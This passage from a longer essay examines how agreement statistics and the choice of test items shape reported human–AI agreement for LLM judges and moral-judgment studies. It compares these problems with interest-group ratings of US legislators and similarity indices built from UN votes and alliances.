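The range of scores also depends on the questions. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges matched people between 79% and 85% of the time, excluding ties. On JudgeBench, the same judges range from 65% to 96%. The best MT-Bench result, 85.1%, is almost the same as GPT-4's in 2023, despite three years of rapid progress, though the older figure also excludes contradictory verdicts. The people who voted on MT-Bench often disagreed with each other, which limits how well any judge can do. Zheng and colleagues found that one person's vote matched the majority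 only about 90% of the time without ties, and they treat this as the upper limit for a judge. This leaves little room for a better judge to score higher.

### Why exact match and kappa differ so much on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues' main finding is that exact match (the agreement rate) is 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge on MT-Bench. They attribute the gap to chance agreement. MT-Bench has three labels (A, B and tie), which they describe as balanced, with an expected agreement of about one third. By their account, an exact match of 0.80 to 0.85 corresponds to a kappa of around 0.48.

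The arithmetic doesn't work. With an exact match of 0.85 and an expected agreement of one third,

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.78$$

The gap would then be about 7 points. With three balanced labels, a kappa of 0.48 implies raw agreement of only about 65%. Raw agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.48 could describe the same answers only if the agreement expected by chance were 0.71, which would require one label to be far more common than the others.

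The exact match and kappa figures probably come from different sets of items. Exact match excludes human ties, both in the paper's definition and in the full results table in the appendix. Neither place gives this exclusion for kappa, and the appendix lists MT-Bench as 2,391 items with the labels A, B and tie, so kappa seems to include the ties.

The votes in Zheng and colleagues' study make it possible to check this explanation. Their figures for pairs of people imply that about a fifth of human votes were ties. Take 100 comparisons, of which people called 20 a tie and split the rest evenly between A and B. Suppose a judge never declares a tie, picks each side half the time and matches people on 85% of the other 80 comparisons. It then has 68 matches out of 100. Expected agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40, and

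$$\kappa = \frac{0.68 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} \approx 0.47$$

In this example, counting the ties lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.68, and correcting for chance lowers it to 0.47, very close to the published 0.48. With three balanced labels, ties would account for 0.20 of the drop and chance for 0.17. So roughly half of the gap that Norman and colleagues attribute to chance seems to come from leaving ties out of one figure and including them in the other.

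JudgeBench shows a similar mismatch. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher exact match than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.964 to 0.956) but a lower kappa (0.841 to 0.875). If exact match and kappa covered the same items, the agreement expected by chance would be 0.77 for Gemini and 0.65 for Claude. Two judges that match nearly every label on the same test should not differ that much. Perhaps exact match also leaves out items on which the judge declared a tie or gave no usable verdict. For Gemini, leaving out about 5% of items would be enough to produce the published figures.

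Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa beside exact match is still sound, but a reader can only interpret the two numbers together if they cover the same items.

The mean gap between exact match and kappa is about 39 points on MT-Bench and 10 on RewardBench. The gap is smaller on RewardBench mainly because most of the judges make few errors there. When two labels are equally common and both figures cover the same items, the gap equals the judge's error rate. The paper instead attributes the smaller gap to balanced labels raising expected agreement, but balanced labels give the lowest expected agreement when two parties have the same base rates.

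### Other ways of selecting items

Many benchmark builders keep only items on which several people agreed. This removes careless answers, but it also changes which questions remain. Suppose a test has 500 easy questions on which 95% of people give the common answer and 500 divisive ones on which 60% do. A model that always gives the common answer matches a randomly chosen person 77.5% of the time. If the builders ask three people each question and keep it only if all three agree, about 429 of the easy questions and 140 of the divisive ones remain. The model then matches the remaining labels 94% of the time, although neither the model nor the level of disagreement among people has changed.

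The filter also makes people look more unanimous than they are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that human agreement is perfect by construction on items where every rater gave the same score.

*RewardBench* reports that one reward model, FsfairX, scored 99.4 on ordinary chat pairs and 74.9 on a group of older preference datasets. A developer could truthfully advertise either number as agreement with human choices. The benchmark was designed to use pairs with a clear, checkable reason to prefer one response, because disagreement among annotators had limited accuracy on some older datasets to between 60% and 70%.

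The 99.4 is so high partly because many of the chat pairs are very unequal. One subset pairs responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Another pairs responses rated 10 out of 10 with responses rated 1. Nearly any judge can get these right. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern on MT-Bench, where GPT-4's agreement with people, excluding ties, rose from 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The 85% average therefore depends on which six chatbots the researchers included. If they had used six equally good ones, it would probably have been closer to 70%.

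Easy pairs are useful for catching a broken judge, but they are a poor guide to how well a judge will compare two versions of the same chatbot, whose responses are mostly similar in quality.

Other benchmark builders look for questions that models get wrong. About 70% of the hard chat pairs in *RewardBench* come from sets designed to fool LLM judges. On *JudgeBench*, a judge using GPT-4o scored 56.6% in the original tests, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Such tests find weaknesses efficiently, but their scores don't measure how often the judge would be wrong in ordinary use.

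Choosing questions because a model failed them can also be unfair to particular models. Suppose two models each match people on 800 of 1,000 questions and make their mistakes independently. If a builder keeps only the 200 questions that the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0% and the second about 80%, although they are equally good. If the models tend to fail on the same questions, the second model will score lower than that but still have an advantage. A fair comparison would require choosing the questions without using either model's answers.

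### Hand-picked votes in the US Congress

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in interest groups' ratings of US legislators. *More than a score*, a history of these ratings, traces them to two groups founded in the mid-twentieth century, the liberal Americans for Democratic Action (ADA) and the conservative Americans for Constitutional Action. Each group picked a set of votes and published the percentage on which a legislator had voted the way the group wanted. Political scientists have widely used this agreement rate to measure how liberal or conservative a legislator is.

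Americans for Democratic Action (ADA) rates legislators on 20 votes a year and tends to choose close ones. Interest groups remove the consensus votes this way, which makes legislators look further apart than they are. James Snyder called this "artificial extremism" in a 1992 article. AI evaluators who drop ties and disputed items make the opposite selection, since they remove the contested questions.

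To see how it works, line up the members of a legislature from left to right. Suppose each vote divides the line at one point, with everyone to the left voting one way and everyone to the right voting the other. If no majority is larger than 60%, every dividing point falls between the 40th and the 60th percentile. The leftmost 40% of members then always vote together and score 100% with a liberal group, while the rightmost 40% always score 0%. In general, if the largest majority on the chosen votes is m, the share of members with a perfect score or a zero is at least

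$$2(1 - m)$$

This is 80% of members when m is 0.6, and 40% when m is 0.8. It holds even if most members have moderate views, because the formula depends only on their order. A member at the 39th percentile gets the same score as the most left-wing member of the house. Real legislators don't vote this neatly, so real scores are less extreme.

*Measuring Foreign Policy Positions of Members of the US Congress* (Jeong 2016) argues that existing foreign policy ratings make members look more extreme than they are because the ratings use a few controversial votes. Jeong reports in the supplemental files that the 40 House votes Americans for Democratic Action chose for its ratings in 1993 and 1994 had an average majority of 59%. Only one had a majority above 80%, although more than a dozen foreign policy votes in that period did.

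Jeong then simulated a house of 434 members and 100 votes, with three levels of real division between the parties. A simulated ADA rated the members using only votes with majorities of up to 60%, 70% or 80%. The ratings exaggerated the division most when they were based on only the closest votes. The exaggeration was smaller when the parties really were far apart, but it didn't disappear. The pattern held across fifty repetitions. Because Jeong knew the members' true positions, this is strong evidence that selection alone can create the effect, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect in Congress, where the positions are unknown.

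Jeong's remedy is to use all foreign policy votes and estimate each member's position with a statistical model. Herron (2000), in *Cutpoint-Adjusted Interest Group Ratings*, proposes correcting the published ratings. In simulations, this correction brought the ratings closer to members' true preferences. But Kisaalita (2020), in the dissertation *Pick Your Poison*, argues that choosing votes carefully can give a more accurate picture of where legislators stand, and that problems arise when groups use biased or unsound standards to decide which votes are important.

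Even an interest group with consistent standards has to choose from different votes each year. As Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder (1999) point out in *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers*, this means the scoring scale can shift and stretch. A senator's rating might rise from 60 to 70 because the senator became more liberal, or because that year's list contained easier votes for a moderate. It is impossible to tell which from the raw scores alone. Comparisons between states in the UN General Assembly have the same problem because its agenda changes. So does an AI developer that replaces its test questions between two versions of a model, unless it also runs the old model on the new questions.

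## What do questions that nearly everyone answers alike do to the score?

Consensus items push models' scores closer together. If one model matches people on 60 of 100 contested items and another on 70, their scores differ by ten percentage points. Adding 900 consensus items that both models get right, such as whether it is wrong to poison a neighbour's dog, raises the scores to 96% (960 of 1,000) and 97% (970 of 1,000). The gap shrinks to one point, although neither model has changed an answer.

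If c is the share of consensus items and both models match all of them, the gap between their overall scores is

$$A_2 - A_1 = (1 - c)(a_2 - a_1)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their agreement rates on the contested items. With c = 0.9, nine tenths of the difference disappears. Mismatches are a better guide here, because the first model has 40 and the second 30 however many consensus items the evaluator adds.

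But that holds only if both models are perfect on the consensus items. If the second model gets 1% of them wrong, its score drops to 96.1%, almost level with the first. If it gets 2% wrong, it scores 95.2% and falls behind. You can't tell from the totals alone whether a model differs from people on contested questions or on consensus items.

Correcting for chance with kappa doesn't help much. If people and both models say yes to half the contested items and half the easy ones, expected agreement is 0.50 throughout. The two models' kappas are then 0.20 and 0.40 on the contested items, but 0.92 and 0.94 on the full set. Kappa discounts matches that arise because one answer is common, but not matches that arise because the questions are easy.

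### Why correlation is no cure

When the answers are ratings on a scale, evaluators often report a correlation instead of an agreement rate. For people's ratings x and a model's ratings y, the usual coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. A value of 1 means that the two sets of ratings rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relation. Each item adds the product of its two distances from the average to the top of the fraction, so an extreme item counts far more than a middling one.

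A few extreme items can therefore produce nearly all of the correlation. Imagine 100 acts rated from −4 to 4. On 90 of them, the model's ratings are unrelated to people's, and both sets of ratings vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. On the other ten, the model and people agree exactly, rating five terrible acts −4 and five admirable acts 4. Those ten acts add 160 to the numerator of r and the other 90 add about nothing, so r is about 160/250, or 0.64. Many researchers would call that a fairly strong correlation, even though the model's ratings don't predict people's on 90 of the 100 acts.

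### The 0.95 correlation between GPT-3.5 and people

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3.5, a long outdated OpenAI model, on 464 short moral scenarios from five published papers. The acts in them ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. The model was given 16 other scenarios as examples, and its ratings of the 464 correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings.

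The paper called the finding "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral judgments might be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on plain features of a scenario, such as an intentional act and a vulnerable victim. It also reported exceptions in cases where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and GPT-3.5 judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

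Averages also conceal disagreement, since an average of zero may mean that everyone finds an act neutral or that half the participants condemn it and half admire it. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) tried to replicate 14 psychology studies with the same version of GPT-3.5. They couldn't analyse six of them because the model gave nearly the same answer every time to some nuanced political and moral questions. Harding and colleagues (2024) replied directly to the 2023 paper in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, arguing that human subjects are indispensable.

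The scenarios themselves made a high correlation easy to get. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, had new participants rate 30 of them from −4 to 4. Every average was either −1.96 or lower, or 2.4 or higher, with nothing in between. The paper prints the averages for people and for GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, so it is possible to recompute the correlation within each group:

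| Scenarios | Number | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, original wording | 30 | 0.99 |
| Good acts only | 16 | −0.09 |
| Bad acts only | 14 | 0.56 |

A rater that gave 4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would also reach 0.99, so that score is no evidence that the model can tell a good act from a better one. The low figures don't prove that it can't, because the groups are small and the ratings within each are close together. The full set of 464 may contain more middling scenarios than these 30.

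Correlation also doesn't measure whether a model's ratings are as high or low as people's. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations and were generally more extreme. One model used only nine distinct values, while people's averaged ratings took 57. That comparison is a little unfair, because averaging over hundreds of people produces fractions that a single rater would seldom give.

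Schröder and colleagues then changed a few words in each scenario to change its meaning. For example, cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. Across four models, correlations with people's ratings fell from between 0.97 and 0.99 to between 0.46 and 0.64. The researchers conclude that models respond to the wording more than the meaning. The beard answer is a mistake, but the rewording also removed most of the extreme items, which alone would lower the correlations. People's averages were between −2 and 2 on 28 of the 30 new scenarios, compared with one of the originals.

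Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, objected that some of the new scenarios made little sense, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. They collected ratings from 727 people on 72 of the original scenarios and 72 clearer rewordings. Four models correlated with people at 0.89 to 0.95 on the rewordings, so confusing wording probably explains part of the earlier fall. Which model looks best depends on whether it is judged by correlation or error. Over both sets, GPT-5 had the highest correlation, at 0.97, but Qwen-3-32B came closer to people's ratings, with a mean squared error of 0.57 against GPT-5's 1.00.

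The same paper reports much lower correlations on 36 survey questions about family and gender roles, asked in 32 countries. GPT-4.1 reached 0.60 when each country's average counted separately and 0.68 on global averages. Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.50 and 0.52. Different models rated the scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. But within the scenarios, too, the models made larger errors where people's ratings varied more.

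### Sorting items by human agreement

A direct remedy is to group items by how much people agree on them and report a score for each group, which statisticians call stratifying. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used stratifying to test LLM judges on several datasets. In one of them, MNLI, five people judged each pair of sentences, saying whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

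Their main measure is Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected index that works with any number of raters. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 and 0 mean the same as for kappa. Here are the results for Claude 3 Sonnet on one part of MNLI:

| People's answers | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between model and majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
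| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five the same | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four the same | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer the same | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all items, the model seems to do slightly better than people. Separating the items by how much people agree shows that it does much worse than people on the unanimous items and much better on the divided ones.

The AI's lead over people on divided items is suspicious because random answers can also produce a lead. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, their agreement with each other is zero, but a coin toss always matches one of them. Elangovan and colleagues simulated a random labeller and found that it could appear to beat people when enough of the items were uncertain.

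Part of the model's lead also arises because people in the table have to match one another, while the model only has to match the majority. Elangovan and colleagues' percentages compare the two more evenly by counting how often each person matches the majority. By that count, people lead the model 88% to 82% on the whole set. This somewhat favors people, since each person's own answer helps form the majority.

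The study of moral questions by Machidon and colleagues has the same mismatch. Its three frontier models matched the majority answer 88% to 89% of the time, and two annotators matched each other 88% of the time. With three annotators and two possible answers, that pairwise rate implies that annotators matched the panel's majority about 94% of the time on average. Comparing the models with the pairwise rate makes them look as close to people as people are to one another, but a fair figure for a person outside the panel probably lies between 88% and 94%.

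Models also match people less closely on real dilemmas as people disagree more. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that did. These shares were close when at least 90% of people agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, they differed by about 34 percentage points for OpenAI's models, which often gave the same verdict nearly every time. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how models allocate scarce resources, likewise found that models can look aligned in clear cases but differ sharply from people in contested ones.

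Some of that pattern is built into Russo and colleagues' measure. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would be 5 points off when 95% of people agree and 45 points off when 55% do.

### Putting a person in the judge's place

He and colleagues designed their study to separate real leads on contested items from artificial ones. They reanalysed three software benchmarks, each with a judge that had done well in the original study:

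- Code summaries: 1,163 descriptions of Java and Python code, each with three ratings for adequacy of content, conciseness and fluency. The judge was GPT-4-turbo.
- Commit messages: 400 notes in which developers describe a change to their code. Six people rated how well each note explained what had changed and why. The judge was GPT-4.
- Code readability: 124 pieces of Java code, each rated by nine students. The judge was Mistral Large.

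They sorted items into high, partial and low agreement. A summary counted as contested (low agreement) if all three ratings differed. A commit message counted as contested if its highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. They used a version of alpha that gives large differences between ratings more weight than small ones.

The raw gap is the alpha among people minus the judge's alpha with the pooled rating, which is the median of the panel. A negative gap favours the judge. But a median smooths out individual quirks, so it is an easier target than another person's rating. The matched gap gives people a similar target. It holds out each rater in turn, compares that person's ratings with the median of the remaining raters, and subtracts the judge's alpha from the result:

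$$\Delta_{\text{matched}} = \alpha_{\text{held-out person}} - \alpha_{\text{judge}}$$

Some of the results, with gaps calculated before rounding:

| Items | Judge | People with each other | Held-out person | Raw gap | Matched gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Java summaries, adequacy, all 594 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 | +0.23 | +0.26 |
| Java summaries, adequacy, 23 contested | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.42 | −0.43 |
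| Commit messages, why, all 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Commit messages, why, 200 contested | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 | −0.24 | −0.06 |
| Readability, all 124 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 | −0.05 | +0.12 |

The benchmarks and criteria give nine comparisons over all items. The held-out person leads in all nine, by 0.03 to 0.30, though the leads on readability and on "why" could be noise.

On contested commit messages, matching removes most of GPT-4's apparent advantage, and the remaining 0.06 isn't statistically significant. Matching makes almost no difference on contested summaries because each has only three ratings. The held-out person's rating is therefore compared with the median of two, which is hardly less noisy than a single rating.

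Matching also leaves a selection problem. An item counts as contested because its raters disagreed, so the same ratings then show low agreement among people. A rater who gave one odd score, perhaps by accident, makes the item contested and also gets a lower agreement score for it. The judge had no part in selecting the items, so its score isn't lowered in this way.

He et al. used two controls for this. One, the split-panel control, needs at least six raters. The summaries have too few, so they ran it on the commit messages. Three raters decide which messages are contested, and the other three provide the ratings for the comparison. The result is averaged over all 20 ways of choosing the first three. With this control, the matched gap on contested "why" ratings is −0.03, which is practically zero.

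In the other control, the constant-quality null, one human rater acts as the judge, and a summary is contested if the remaining two disagree. This human judge also appears to beat people on adequacy, with a matched gap of −0.48 for Java and −0.39 for Python. An ordinary rater can't be systematically better than ordinary raters, so the lead must come from how the items were selected. On the same summaries and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo's gap was −0.26 for Java and −0.30 for Python, a smaller lead than a person gets from selection alone.

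### The 2026 models on the same benchmarks

He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Over all items, the three models scored significantly below the held-out person in all nine comparisons. On contested "why" ratings, their alphas were 0.50 to 0.56, above the 0.40 among people but below the held-out person's 0.57. The raw comparison with the 0.40 would again have suggested that the models were ahead of people.

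The more surprising results are on items where every rater gave the same score:

| Unanimous items | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Java summaries, adequacy | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Python summaries, adequacy | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Java summaries, conciseness | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Commit messages, what | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
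| Commit messages, why | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The human figure is 1.00 in every row only because the items were chosen for unanimity. When He and colleagues chose the unanimous commit messages using only the other raters' answers, the held-out rater reached 0.93 on "what" and 0.76 on "why". GPT-4 was still significantly lower on both, so its shortfall on these messages is real, though smaller than it appears in the table. He and colleagues didn't report this check for the newer models.

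The very low "why" figures are also partly due to the index. Most of these messages had similar scores, and alpha, like kappa, drops when one answer dominates. Alpha also counts it as disagreement when a model is consistently one point stricter than people, even if both rank the messages in the same order.

Another disadvantage for the newer models was that He and colleagues reused the published prompts word for word, and the original studies had picked the judges and some of the prompts because they worked best on these items. The results are good evidence that a more capable model doesn't automatically score software as these raters did, but weak evidence that the 2026 models are worse judges of software.

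Two systems that combine several judging agents did no better overall, although both came close to people on readability. He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, which gives contested items little weight.

### What evaluators lose by dropping consensus items

Because consensus items make differences harder to see in the score, an evaluator may want to drop them and test only contested ones. The UN voting record already lacks many consensus items, since the General Assembly adopts many resolutions without a vote. In AI evaluation, dropping consensus items can hide the most important failures.

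Suppose two models each match people on 70 of 100 contested items. One also matches people on all 900 consensus items, while the other disagrees with them on nine, approving of things like poisoning the neighbour's dog. On the contested items alone, the models tie at 70%. On the full set they score 97.0% and 96.1%, a gap unlikely to alarm anyone. The difference between the models is obvious only when the evaluator reports consensus items separately and lists the mismatches.

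A mismatch on a consensus item is much stronger evidence that something is wrong than a mismatch on a contested question, because the model agrees with almost nobody instead of with a sizable minority. Elangovan and colleagues apply this to medicine, where a model judge that contradicts firm and consistent human labels may have serious deficiencies. In their test on SNLI, a dataset of 10,000 items similar to MNLI, all five people gave the same answer to about 5,500 items, and Claude 3 Sonnet gave a different answer to roughly 1,100 of those. These errors don't show different values, since the questions were about what a sentence implies, but a test without unanimous items would have missed them all.

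Rare departures are also hard to rule out. If a model matches people on all n consensus items in a random sample, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of departure is roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

A model with a perfect score on 900 items could still depart from what nearly everyone accepts on about 0.33% of similar questions, or about 3,300 in a million.

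## What did scholars of UN voting learn from counting shared votes?

Scholars of international relations wanted to measure shared preferences because many of their theories depend on them. These theories predict that governments with similar aims will trade more, send each other more aid and fight fewer wars, as Häge explains in *Choice or Circumstance?* (2011). To test them, a researcher needs a number for how similar the preferences of each pair of states are in every year.

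Researchers cannot ask every government, past and present, about its aims, so they infer preferences from public records. They use military alliances, which the standard data trace back to 1816, and votes in the United Nations General Assembly, where each member state has one vote and can vote yes, vote no or abstain. Between 1998 and 2013, more than 50 published studies used the UN votes, according to a count cited in *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly* (Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby 2022).

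### From Lijphart's index to S

In 1963 Arend Lijphart proposed an index of agreement that is close to a plain agreement rate. Two states get one point when they vote the same way and half a point when only one of them abstains. The index is the total divided by the number of votes. If two states vote alike on 60 of 100 resolutions, only one abstains on 20, and they oppose each other on 20, they score 0.70.

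Bruce Bueno de Mesquita took a different approach in 1975. He compared alliances, using a rank correlation called tau-b that the statistician Maurice Kendall had published in 1938. Researchers grade a state's tie to every other state from 0 for no alliance to 3 for a defence pact. They then take each pair of third countries and check whether the two states rank them in the same order:

$$\tau_b = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{u_1 u_2}}$$

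Here $P$ is the number of pairs that both states rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. The term $u_1$ is the number of pairs in which the first state ranks one member above the other, and $u_2$ is the same count for the second state.

Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter objected in 1999 that tau-b measures whether rankings move together, which is different from whether commitments match. Suppose that one state has a defence pact with every country to which another has only promised consultation, and that neither has any other alliance. Tau-b would be 1, although none of their commitments are the same. Signorino and Ritter proposed S instead:

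$$S = 1 - 2 \cdot \frac{\sum_i |x_i - y_i|}{\sum_i d_{max}}$$

The two states' positions on item i are $x_i$ and $y_i$, and $d_{max}$ is the largest possible difference on one item. The fraction is the observed disagreement as a share of the maximum possible. S is 1 when the two records match exactly and −1 when they are as different as possible.

When the items are UN votes, with an abstention counted as halfway between yes and no, that fraction is 1 minus Lijphart's index. The two states in the example above have a disagreement of 0.30 and an S of 0.40. S therefore ranks pairs of states in the same order as the 1963 index, though S soon became the standard measure in the field. Erik Gartzke's widely used "affinity" scores apply similar formulas to UN votes. Gartzke used a rank correlation in 1998, and by 2007 a version of S that drops every vote on which either state abstained.

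Häge points out that S can also be written as a chance-corrected index. Kappa and pi, which an earlier section derived, both have the form

$$1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. S has this form too, with $D_e$ fixed at one half for every pair of states in every year. With yes-or-no data, this amounts to assuming that each state tosses a coin over every alliance or vote. Real states have few alliances and mostly vote yes.

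### Why Britain looked closer to China than to the United States

Häge calculated S from the alliances of the permanent members of the UN Security Council between 1950 and 1990. Throughout the Cold War, Britain scored considerably higher with China than with the United States. Its score with the Soviet Union was about the same as its score with the United States, and sometimes higher.

This happens because most pairs of states have no alliance. Britain and China were both unallied with most of the world, and S counts each country that neither was allied with as a match. The United States had many allies that Britain lacked, and S counts each of those as a mismatch.

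Häge's invented tables show the problem with simple numbers. In each row below, states X and Y disagree on 40% of possible alliances:

| | Both allied | Only X | Only Y | Neither | S | Pi | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alliances common | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Alliances rare | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| X has more allies | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

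In the second row, each state is allied with 20% of countries and they share no allies. Their records therefore differ on 40% of countries, the most possible with so few alliances. Chance alone would produce disagreement of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so kappa and pi are both 1 − 0.40/0.32 = −0.25. S is 1 − 0.40/0.50 = 0.20, the same as in the first row. When kappa or pi replaces S, Britain's scores with France and the United States stay fairly high, but its scores with China and the Soviet Union are negative for most of the period.

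Kappa and pi differ in the third row. X is allied with 70% of countries and Y with 30%, and all of Y's allies are also allies of X. Kappa adjusts for the difference in how many allies they have, while pi counts it as disagreement. Häge preferred kappa for alliances, because a small state such as Luxembourg may have few allies only because it can't defend distant countries. He preferred pi for UN votes, because a state can vote yes as easily as no, so a difference in how often two states vote yes probably reflects a difference in what they want.

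Five years later, Häge and Hug (2016), in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, used kappa for votes as well. They argued that the agenda can push two states' voting in opposite directions. For example, in a year with many resolutions on the Middle East, the United States may vote no far more often than France, although neither has changed its policy. The argument is reasonable for comparisons over time. But kappa also discounts the disagreement that results from the United States voting no so often, and those votes are some of the best evidence of how its preferences differ from other countries'.

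Häge judges the indices mainly by whether their scores are plausible, and admits that this is "an especially shaky standard". Plausibility works as a test for Britain in the Cold War because historians already know the answer, but researchers need an index for the pairs of states where nobody knows it, which is most of them.

### Weighting by power

Signorino and Ritter knew that shared absences were a problem, so they gave more weight to ties with powerful states. They used Germany and Russia in 1914 as an example, and Miller reproduces the calculation in *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity*. Of 20 European states, 13 had no alliance with either country. Unweighted S is 0.40, which is implausibly high for two states that went to war that August. S falls to −0.46 when each state is weighted by its share of Europe's military and industrial capabilities.

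The weighted score is more plausible, but much of it comes from two entries. Researchers code every state as its own closest ally, so the entries for Germany and Russia count as complete disagreement unless the two are allied. Those entries carried 46% of the weight, so S could not have been higher than 0.08 even if all their other alliances had been identical.

Kappa, like tau-b, avoids the false impression that Germany and Russia were similar, but it makes them look unrelated rather than hostile. If the data record only whether an alliance exists, the two states disagree on 6 of 20 entries, against 6.4 expected by chance. Kappa is therefore 0.06, close to the tau-b of 0.03.

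Weighting by capabilities also gives most countries almost no weight. In 2016, 176 of 195 states each had less than 1% of the world's capabilities, by Miller's count. For Israel and Jordan in 1950, a weighted index would depend more on their relations with India than with Egypt. Häge adds that weighting is a decision about which items to sample, so researchers can also apply it to kappa or pi.

Alliances have a more basic weakness as evidence of preferences. States often sign non-aggression pacts because they distrust each other, and Miller reports that 56% of the alliances in a major dataset include a promise not to attack, while only about 35% include a promise of defence. Miller concludes that researchers use alliances mainly because the data exist, but still recommends kappa for those who must use them.

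### The capitalist peace

The choice of index can also change what a study concludes. Democracies seldom fight each other, and Gartzke argued in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that the reason is economic development, open financial markets and similar foreign policy interests, not democracy. Gartzke used UN votes to measure how similar countries' interests were, but left that measure out of the statistical model for the outbreak of war because it wasn't statistically significant there.

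Häge put them back, using several indices in turn. A positive coefficient in this table means that war is more likely, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level:

| Index of similar interests | Coefficient for similarity | Coefficient for democracy (the more democratic state's score) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | −0.008 |
| S, Gartzke's version | 2.39* | 0.067* |
| S, counting abstentions | 3.41* | 0.093* |
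| Pi | 1.19 | 0.026 |
| Kappa | −0.08 | −0.009 |

With S in the model, states with similar interests appear more likely to go to war. A rise of 0.5 in Gartzke's own version of S is associated with roughly triple the odds of war. Democracy also becomes statistically significant, which contradicts Gartzke's main claim. Neither result appears when pi or kappa replaces S.

Häge writes that pi and kappa both restore Gartzke's original findings. The full results support this for kappa. With pi, however, the effect of economic development, which Gartzke had found makes war between neighbours less likely, narrowly misses significance.

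This replication is good evidence that the choice of index can determine a finding, but weak evidence that kappa measures preferences better than S. Kappa has almost no relationship with war in this model, so adding it leaves the other results as they were. The models with S fit the data better than the model with kappa (log-likelihoods of about −171 to −174 against −180, where values closer to zero are better). S therefore reflects something associated with war, even if it isn't shared interests. S may be high for any two states that usually vote with the Assembly's large majority, and many of these pairs may have been poor neighbouring states with disputed borders.

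### Decisions without a vote

Most of these studies used only roll calls, in which the UN records how each state voted. Häge and Hug found that roll calls decided between about 10% and 50% of resolutions in nearly every year from 1945 to 2011. The Assembly adopted most of the others by consensus, without a vote. Studies that use only roll calls therefore usually leave out at least half of all decisions on resolutions, and the share they leave out varies from year to year.

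An example from Häge and Hug shows why the variation matters. The Assembly adopts ten resolutions in each of two years, and the United States and the Soviet Union take the same positions in both years. They both support four resolutions, oppose each other on three and both abstain on one. On the other two, one country abstains and the other does not, which counts as half a disagreement. Their disagreement is (3 + 2 × 0.5)/10 = 0.40.

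In the first year, all other states also support two of the four resolutions that both powers support, so the Assembly adopts those two by consensus. In the second year, the other states support all four. A researcher who counts only roll calls has eight resolutions in the first year and six in the second. The table adds S and kappa, with the kappas for roll calls recomputed from the example:

| | Resolutions | Disagreement | S | Kappa |
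| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either year, with consensus decisions | 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| First year, roll calls only | 8 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Second year, roll calls only | 6 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

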